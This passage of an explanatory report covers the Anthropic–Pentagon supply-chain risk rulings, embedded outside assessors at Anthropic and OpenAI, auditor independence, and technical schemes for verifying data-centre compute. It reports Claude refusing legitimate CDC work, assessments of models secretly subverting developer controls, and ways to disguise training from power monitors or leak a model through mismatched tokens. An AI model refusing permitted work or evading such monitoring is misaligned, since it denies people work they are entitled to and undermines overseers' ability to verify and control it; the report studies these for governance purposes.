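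On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon on September 25. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### How both rulings can stand

The courts were interpreting different laws. Lin's case concerned section 3252 of the military code, and the Washington case concerned section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the wording of the two laws.

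| | California (section 3252) | Washington (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the law require hostile conduct? | Yes | No |
| Should Anthropic have had notice first? | Yes, because nothing made the case urgent | No, because the Pentagon had good reason to act quickly |
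| Did the Pentagon punish speech? | Yes | No |

Lin found no grounds for the Pentagon to suspect secret sabotage. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He never explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, although the rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.

The D.C. Circuit asked whether Anthropic might shape Claude's behaviour in ways the Pentagon didn't want. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's reasons. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" and said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, according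 to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The courts' readings of the two laws are compatible, because a supplier with no wish to sabotage its customer can still build a product that refuses some orders. Their findings on speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin pointed out that Michael's memo cited Anthropic's hostility in the press as a reason for raising the company's risk level. Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's safety advocacy for years.

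The courts may have differed partly because they were reviewing different things. Lin's case included the February 27 posts, in which Trump called Anthropic "woke" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance, while the Washington case concerned the formal designation. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes the findings as inconsistent, which seems right. Both rulings can still take effect because they concern different designations.

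In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate", like the words around it, should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. National Law Review observes that the majority's broader reading could cover a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay, or one that sends out updates. If almost any software supplier could qualify, the label is little evidence that a particular one is dangerous.

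### What an inspection could have settled

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Engineers can check whether this is true. Anthropic's staff testified that the company hands over a finished model, which does not change by itself, and then has no way to access, alter or shut it down. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

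Michael repeated the warning in a court declaration on March 17 but left it out of his next declaration a week later. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that access after delivery was not the Pentagon's "true concern."

This should have been easier to verify than most claims about AI. The developer usually holds the evidence, but here the Pentagon and its contractors controlled the systems that ran Claude. Their engineers could have checked whether anyone at Anthropic had a working connection and whether the installed file still matched the one they had tested. Lin concluded that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if anyone had asked before the designation.

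But an inspection probably would not have prevented the break. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3, more than two months after Michael stopped making the claim. The D.C. Circuit also upheld the designation without relying on that claim.

Control over later versions is harder to check. Anthropic can't update Claude like ordinary software, so it trains a replacement. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the new model before anyone installs it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. These tests should catch a model that openly refuses common orders, but they could easily miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. The government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and "opaque" for the Pentagon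 to evaluate like hardware.

The Pentagon had some reason for concern, since Claude had refused legitimate government work before. In 2025 it rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. The incident shows that training can cause refusals a customer doesn't expect, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic would cause them deliberately.

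Other developers' models are just as opaque, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than those models. According to Lin, Anthropic differed in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company. Anthropic's refusal showed that it would accept heavy losses to keep its limits, but a company planning secret sabotage would have been better off signing the contract and saying nothing. The government also argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future model whatever the contract allowed, so signing would not have removed that fear.

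A better agreement could have reduced the risk from new versions by requiring Anthropic to list the restrictions it trained into each one and to support the old version until the new one passed the Pentagon's tests. The Pentagon already decides when to install a new model, but if it refused every replacement, it would eventually be left with an outdated one.

Better evidence would have done less to settle who decides on permitted uses. Joint trials could have measured how often Claude misidentifies a target, and good results might have changed Amodei's mind about autonomous weapons. But the surveillance dispute was mostly about whether existing law protects Americans well enough and whose judgement should prevail if it doesn't. The two sides had different interests here, and could have agreed on every test result without resolving the dispute. Changing suppliers would have ended it, and Lin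 said the Pentagon was free to do so.

### One government, many offices

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, the company briefed several agencies on its new Mythos model, and Amodei held talks at the White House that the court record calls "productive and constructive." Lin cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying the model. Anthropic also renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI during the dispute.

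This suggests that trust forms with particular offices and the people in them more than with a government as a whole. But need could also explain much of this behaviour. An agency that distrusted Anthropic might still have wanted Mythos to find flaws in its own software, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with any office that would deal with it.

Good relations with one office gave Anthropic little protection from the others. After Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting ties, even though the court record contains no complaint from them about supply-chain risk. Lin later found that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully. Good relations with one office also gave little protection against the June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So a developer that trusts the officials who test its models still has to consider what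 a cabinet secretary or the president might do.

### What the contract did

The dispute began when the Pentagon tried to remove the written limits. It had worked under them for about two years, so the limits alone didn't cause the break. Hegseth's January order probably made a compromise harder, because it turned a point in one negotiation into a rule for the whole department.

The existing terms were not entirely clear either. An Anthropic executive, talking to another Pentagon supplier, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but Michael still cited the episode as a reason for distrust. The D.C. Circuit, apparently referring to the same episode, said it had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as expected.

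A contract also couldn't stop the government from using powers it held outside the contract. It might have helped if the contract had named someone who could quickly settle disputes about permitted uses, and had set out an orderly handover in case talks failed. But the Pentagon already had ordinary ways to stop buying Claude, and Hegseth chose a penalty that reached Anthropic's other customers. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the broadest part of that penalty, which forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

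### What other developers may have learned

There is little direct evidence of how the penalty changed other developers' behaviour, so the lessons they drew have to be inferred. The most obvious lesson is to accept the military's terms. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater," but he was criticising a competitor hours after losing the Pentagon's business.

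Seventeen former national security officials, who served under both parties, argue in a brief that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). This is somewhat overstated, since the Pentagon objected to limits on use, not to every kind of safeguard. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could extend to other restrictions that a company trains into its models.

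Developers could also conclude that a large company can survive a fight with the Pentagon. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. But Lin's injunction had blocked the broadest restrictions for most of that time, and a smaller developer might not have lasted long enough to win in court.

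The penalty may also discourage candour. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and Michael held the company's public statements against it in his memo. A developer that has read both documents may tell officials less about how it trains its models and where they are unreliable, which would leave the Pentagon less informed about the systems it still buys.

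## Company promises and outside assessors

Officials can still read a developer's public promises when it tells them less in private. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined them a year later. They promised, among other things, to test powerful models before release, share information about dangers, and protect the weights of unreleased models.

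Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on these promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three indicators covering cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

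The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US centre.

A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. However, at least one company had published enough to meet each of the security indicators, so the others could probably have said more.

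High scores can be misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many made no such products, so they met the promise automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the promises were closer to what the first group already did. Downs and colleagues made the same objection to high rates of treaty compliance.

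At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to publish frameworks stating what levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those levels. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally set no numerical limits on risk and didn't specify what would make them pause development. These scores aren't comparable with the White House ones, because the criteria cover good practice beyond what the companies had promised. They also cover only the written frameworks, so a company could score well without following its own.

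### From pledges to people inside

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access." These evaluators are called embedded assessors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and question the staff who make them. They can therefore check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which no outsider can do from published documents.

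The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control the results. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, both companies were still seeking strict control over what was published as of October 5, although Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control." The companies feared that assessors would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the report's account of the negotiations didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

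The agreed terms still give some assessors more freedom than they had a year earlier. Contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices,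 but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Under the general terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

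| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Access and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, a safety lab | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Saved versions of the model and records from that one run |
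| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, and a public report that leaves out internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Anthropic gave one assessor broad access, while OpenAI gave four assessors narrower tasks. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but its task at OpenAI is smaller. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know about some of the gaps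 in its access.

The rules on talking to staff are a more serious limit. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If other employees approach the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors also can't read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

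A worried employee would have good reason to stay quiet under these rules. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. He also points out that none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is a large omission because compliance is the hardest thing to judge from published documents.

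The agreements do give assessors more time. After the Hugging Face break-in, outside investigators had two days on site at first and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Apollo's four months should let people read more of the evidence themselves.

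Anthropic's terms for METR don't apply to its other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic gives assessors one of three levels of access, and says it may move SecureBio to a higher level after this review. This resembles Watson's advice to start small, except that Anthropic alone decides when an assessor has earned more access.

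### A report without its evidence

An earlier review of Anthropic shows how much evidence redaction can remove from a report. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with research caused most of the speed-up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

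METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is better evidence of METR's independence than any clause in its contract, since an assessor that wanted to please the company would not have raised the point.

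In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR.

That is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from a government. In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026) refused on the company's behalf, for similar reasons, in a letter dated December 4 and titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title. He accepted that Anthropic might have a case against publication,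 but said it could still show the committee the material in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Anthropic may fear a leak, or similar requests from other parliaments. But unless it agrees, the committee has to take METR's conclusions on trust.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the government examiners who work inside large banks. A big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place staff inside to notice dangerous ones early. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

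The biggest difference is legal power. Federal examiners of American national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime. If examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it and, in serious cases, remove its managers. METR and Apollo can't compel anyone to answer a question, and they couldn't order a company to stop training if they found a serious danger.

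A bank also can't choose its examiners or tell them to leave, whereas the AI companies picked their assessors, and OpenAI's pilots expire after weeks or months. Congress has not required either company to admit assessors, so Anthropic could decline to continue with METR, though doing so just after a critical report would be embarrassing. Both companies made commitments on outside assessment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but those are voluntary too and don't guarantee access for any particular assessor.

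The AI assessors can speak more freely than bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential. METR can tell the public that it disagrees with Anthropic. Publicity can put some pressure on a company, particularly one with new shareholders, but it works slowly and depends on outsiders understanding the finding.

Regulators may not use the legal powers they have. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, concluded that supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The supervisors did have the power to act. Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the Commons committee wants a British AI regulator to have comparable authority, including powers to require independent verification of safety claims and to pause dangerous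 training.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Payment can compromise an assessor even if its contract promises independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may have another reason to want good relations with Anthropic. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing and equipment costs. But it hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, which would require OpenAI's agreement.

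A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much such arrangements can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

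Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the misreporting was deliberate. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some of the same auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

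The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the central fund, the repeated measurements or the extra pay for accuracy. Governments that copy only the central fund might see much less improvement.

Some parts of the reform would transfer easily to AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a government body could choose the assessors and repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations have the skills and developers worry about assessors moving between rivals. With four candidates and two or three developers, an assessor would soon work for the same company again.

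AI assessors also have no equivalent of the particle limit. Two teams measuring the smoke from a chimney can get nearly the same number, but two competent teams could read the same records of a model's behaviour and disagree about whether it was deceptive. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution partly because the regulator could punish them, so a truthful report about an AI model might change nothing if no official has the authority to act on it.

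METR, Apollo and Transluce seem less likely to invent a result than to miss something because the company didn't let them look. They depend on a public reputation for honesty far more than a little-known pollution auditor does, and METR has already contradicted a company that hosted it. Central payment wouldn't stop them from missing things unless the government also guaranteed access.

### Relying on a report without repeating the work

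A government can't redo four months of work at every developer, especially with a testing body as small as the American one. How far it should rely on an assessor's report depends on what the report concludes and how independent the assessor is.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that an honest assessor would flag 90% of dangerous models and clear 90% of safe ones. If officials are certain that the assessor is honest, a favourable report lowers their estimate to about 3%. If they think there is a 30% chance that the assessor would clear any model to please the developer, the same report lowers their estimate only to about 9%. An unfavourable report raises it to about 69% in both cases, because an assessor that clears every model would never write one. Officials can therefore act on a warning even from an assessor they only partly trust, and should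 concentrate their own checks on favourable reports.

Officials can do much of this checking by sampling. If an assessor reported 100 test results and 20 were wrong, officials who repeated ten at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. If only one result was wrong, the chance would be 10%. Sampling is therefore good at catching careless or dishonest work but can easily miss a single decisive mistake, so officials should always repeat the tests on which the main conclusion depends. They can't repeat an interview in the same way, but they could speak to some of the same employees.

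Officials also need to know exactly what the assessor examined. Apollo's work at OpenAI is a good example because it tests four specific claims, one of which is that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. An official deciding whether to allow a release can see that this claim is relevant but doesn't cover, say, help with biological weapons. A list of the access the company refused would show where the conclusions are weakest.

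The evidence has to reach someone in government. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That may help the company govern itself, but it doesn't help a regulator. A developer could also give the complete findings to a few cleared officials, who would confirm that the redacted evidence supports the published conclusions. The company could also certify to a federal agency that it gave the assessor complete records. This certification would be worth more than the same assurance given to a nonprofit, because knowingly lying to an agency about such a matter is a federal crime.

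In a crisis, even a good report may be out of date. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models in November, after the company had released newer ones. Embedded assessors could tell officials much sooner what had changed, but their confidentiality agreements might prevent it. Developers could agree in advance that assessors may brief named officials in an emergency without asking the company first.

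## Checking what a data centre is doing without seeing its secrets

Embedded assessors can question staff and read internal records because the developer lets them. The United States and China are unlikely to give each other's experts that access, so checks between rivals have to work with less access. Researchers have proposed ways to confirm a few specific facts about a data centre without showing inspectors the models, code or customer data inside it.

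A rival might want evidence for three claims. The first is that a group of chips is used only for inference, which means running finished models for users, and never for training new ones. The second is that the model in use is the one that passed an agreed safety test. Amodo gives both as examples of claims that could support a slowdown. They mean little without the third, that the country has no undeclared data centre where the forbidden work could continue.

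In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories feared that once AI could do AI research, it might progress too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

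The signatories asked for the means to make a pause possible, rather than for a pause itself, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. As with Anthropic's delayed training run, outsiders can't tell from product launches whether a rival is holding back internally, so much of their request is for verification.

### One scheme from start to finish

Several groups have worked on parts of the same basic scheme. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed the part that records what enters and leaves a data centre. With the other parts added, it would work like this:

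1. The operator declares its chips. Inspectors confirm that they are there and that every data cable leaving the building passes through a monitoring device, called a network tap.
2. The device computes a fingerprint of the data passing through and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that anyone with the data can compute but nobody can turn back into the data. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint.
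3. The operator keeps the full records.
4. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random and asks for the matching records.
5. The operator sends those records, and the model that produced them, to a facility that both sides have inspected and neither controls. Computers there check the records against the fingerprints, rerun the jobs and report only whether the results agree.

The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which jobs the verifier will check. If it alters a record afterwards, the record's fingerprint will no longer match. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all of the chips' working time, the operator has little capacity left for anything secret.

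As with the plutonium box, both sides have to trust the monitoring device. Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on any processor that both must trust. Each side supplies some of the components, and glass splitters give each a copy of the light signals in the other's part. The operator can check that only fingerprints reach the verifier, and the verifier can check that the operator hasn't changed them. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to its own number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

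The scheme looks inexpensive compared with the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of records for a site with 100,000 chips would require about €22.5 million in hard drives, less than 1% of the site's cost. This is an upper bound because they assumed a very inefficient way of storing text. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not yet tested the design on real hardware.

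The fingerprints mainly make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, and don't directly prevent the work itself. The scheme also fails if data can leave by some other route, and its designers rely on physical inspectors to rule that out.

### How many jobs to check

If a share *f* of the jobs break the rules and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one violation is:

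1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of jobs break the rules, the chance that 300 random checks all come back clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This hardly depends on the size of the data centre, so the same 300 checks work for a million jobs or a billion. Rarer violations need more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching misreporting that affects one record in a thousand.

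The formula holds only if the record includes every job, the operator can't predict or influence which jobs are chosen, and a rerun always exposes a violation. If reruns expose only half of the violations they examine, 300 checks find a violation 78% of the time, and the verifier needs about 600 to get back to 95%.

The verifier also has to choose which jobs to check in proportion to the computing time they used, rather than giving every job an equal chance. A forbidden training job might be one entry among a million customer requests but use a tenth of the chips' time. If every job were equally likely to be chosen, 300 checks would almost certainly miss it, whereas 30 checks weighted by computing time would find it with about 96% probability.

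If one honest job in a thousand fails its rerun by accident, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The parties would need to agree beforehand how to respond to a single mismatch, and checking a larger second sample is more sensible than making an accusation.

### Why honest reruns can differ

AI models often give different answers to the same question, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and small differences in the order of the calculations change the rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model produced 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs.

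Their method makes reruns much more consistent. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and normally chooses each one partly at random. If the operator records the number that started the random sequence, the verifier can repeat the same choices, and more than 98% of the tokens match. When the operator secretly used a compressed version of the declared model, the method could distinguish it from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Checking is also faster than generating, because the verifier can process a whole answer at once.

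This is the best available evidence that a verifier could check the second claim, that the model in use is the one that passed the test. Ordinary customers also worry about whether they are getting the right model. When Moonshot examined companies that serve its Kimi K2 model, some companies' versions matched the reference version only 61–72% of the time on a rough measure of behaviour. But confirming that a developer uses the tested model doesn't show that the test was good. *Summary*, by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, notes that AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

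The few tokens that don't match could also carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak a very large model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close most of this gap. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has already published software that does this for one of its leading models.

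A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, could in principle replace the shared facility. But the figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite imply that proving one 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 18 days. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore treats such proofs as a fallback for when they mature, and for now relies on rerunning calculations in a facility cut off from outside networks.

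### Electricity as evidence

The operator of a data centre controls the software that reports what its chips are doing, but it can't use that software to change the reading on someone else's power meter. Power use in a large training run also rises and falls about once a second, as thousands of chips calculate together and then use less power while they exchange results.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole facility. From five minutes of readings, their program recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Checking the meter every five minutes would therefore produce about three false alarms a day.

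They then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one was very effective against the program, hiding up to 73% of five-minute samples. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, this disguise also meant using roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result. These results are encouraging, but real buildings may be messier than simulated ones, and some work unrelated to training follows a similar rhythm.

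The same researchers got a much less encouraging result in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), where they asked how much secret computing a power reading could rule out. In the worst case for one common type of Nvidia chip, the reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of calculation faster than others. They also found a way to run the machine that actually hid work equal to at least 41% of its declared capacity.

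A meter shows fairly reliably what kind of work is going on, but it measures the amount poorly. It does far better combined with other checks. When the researchers assumed the verifier could also rerun the declared work and impose several further restrictions, the hidden share fell to 5.9%. If that figure held at a site with 10,000 chips, the operator could still hide the work of about 590.

Sensors on individual chips pick up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of data, their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. A detector trained without examples of the disguise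 being tested caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48–88% of the time, but an additional rule raised this to at least 98%.

A detector that learns known ways of disguising AI training may miss a new one, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, had a detector learn what the declared work looked like and flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the samples of AI training and all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

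The detector's weak point is the recordings it learns from. If inspectors forget to record some permitted activity, the alarm sounds almost constantly, so everyone knows that something is wrong. But if the operator corrupts the recordings, the alarm may stay silent during forbidden training. Inspectors can expose some of these failures by running a known training job to see whether the alarm sounds, but Kimpson found that this test misses others. He used one chip and a tiny model, so the result may not carry over to a large data centre.

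### Secure chips and erased memory

A chip could also keep its own records. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, a protected mode that hides data from the machine's owner and can certify which program ran. Harack and colleagues think verification could start quickly this way on an important share of the world's AI chips. But the verifier has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, because nobody can inspect the complete structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

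Adding new functions would take much longer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty were also the least mature. One is a tamper-resistant counter that adds up a chip's calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough chips had it.

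Separate devices can be simpler. Harack and colleagues think developers could design, build and install some of them after as little as several months of focused work. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival governments could make them together in an older factory. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours an especially blunt option, limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run, which requires exchanging far more data.

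An inspector may also want to check that a machine has nothing hidden in its memory when it starts a monitored job. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey describes a way to do this without trusting the machine. The inspector sends enough random numbers to fill the memory, and the operator has to read them back. Since random numbers can't be compressed, a correct answer leaves no room for anything else. The process is meant to take minutes, although a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe.

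### Looking for undeclared sites

Meters and network taps only monitor the buildings where they are installed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

Sales records and company documents help narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located facilities holding only 15% of the total. Epoch was using public sources to look for large sites, so a government with access to customs records and spies should do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

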